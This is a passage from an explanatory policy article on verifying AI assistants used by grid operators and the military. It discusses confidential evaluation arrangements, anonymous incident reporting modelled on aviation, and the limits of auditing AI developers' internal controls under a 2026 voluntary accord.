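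To protect confidential evidence, Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators and "data vaults" that restrict copying. The company under assessment and the oversight body would receive the full report. The grid company would learn how the model performs in its control room without learning the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits.

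The Pentagon could use a similar arrangement, with full results going to cleared members of Congress. But requiring security clearances would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, and if the Pentagon controls the clearances, it also controls its critics' access to the tests. As a safeguard, a second cleared team, chosen by someone outside the Pentagon, could repeat a random sample of the tests.

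Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. People have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed, because their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

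A version for AI on power grids would need a neutral host and similar legal protection. Anonymity would be harder, because there are thousands of flights a day but perhaps only ten utilities using the assistant. If only one of them had a storm that week, the others would know whose report it was. The host could remove the date and region and wait a few months, but every utility would keep running the faulty assistant in the meantime. The safer course would be to send the utilities a warning at once and publish the anonymous account later. Armed forces could share reports among cleared users in the same way, though the public would then learn little about how often military AI fails.

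### What an audit of a developer's controls would show

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

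On this timetable, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord risks devaluing independent verification, because it endorses self-regulation in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. At an AI developer, they might determine who can approve a release, whether certain tests must come first, and who has access to the model. Financial auditors examine similar controls at large public companies. A good result makes it more likely the accounts are accurate, but it doesn't mean the company's products work.

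An audit of this kind could still help the grid company. If the developer keeps accurate version records and tells customers about changes, the company can check that the model in its control room is the one that evaluators tested. The audit would also make the developer's own test results more credible.

An audit of the developer's model would not measure how reliable a grid operators' assistant is in service. The developer supplies the model, a vendor adds instructions, network data and a screen, and the operators decide what to do with the advice. Two vendors could build on the same audited model, and one product might fail because it displays power-line readings that are ten minutes old. The developer's auditors would not see that fault, or how often operators miss bad advice during a storm.

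The grid company would therefore learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one. If auditors found that the developer changes its models without telling customers, the company would know that its storm test results might already be out of date. If the developer passed, the company would still have to run the storm tests.
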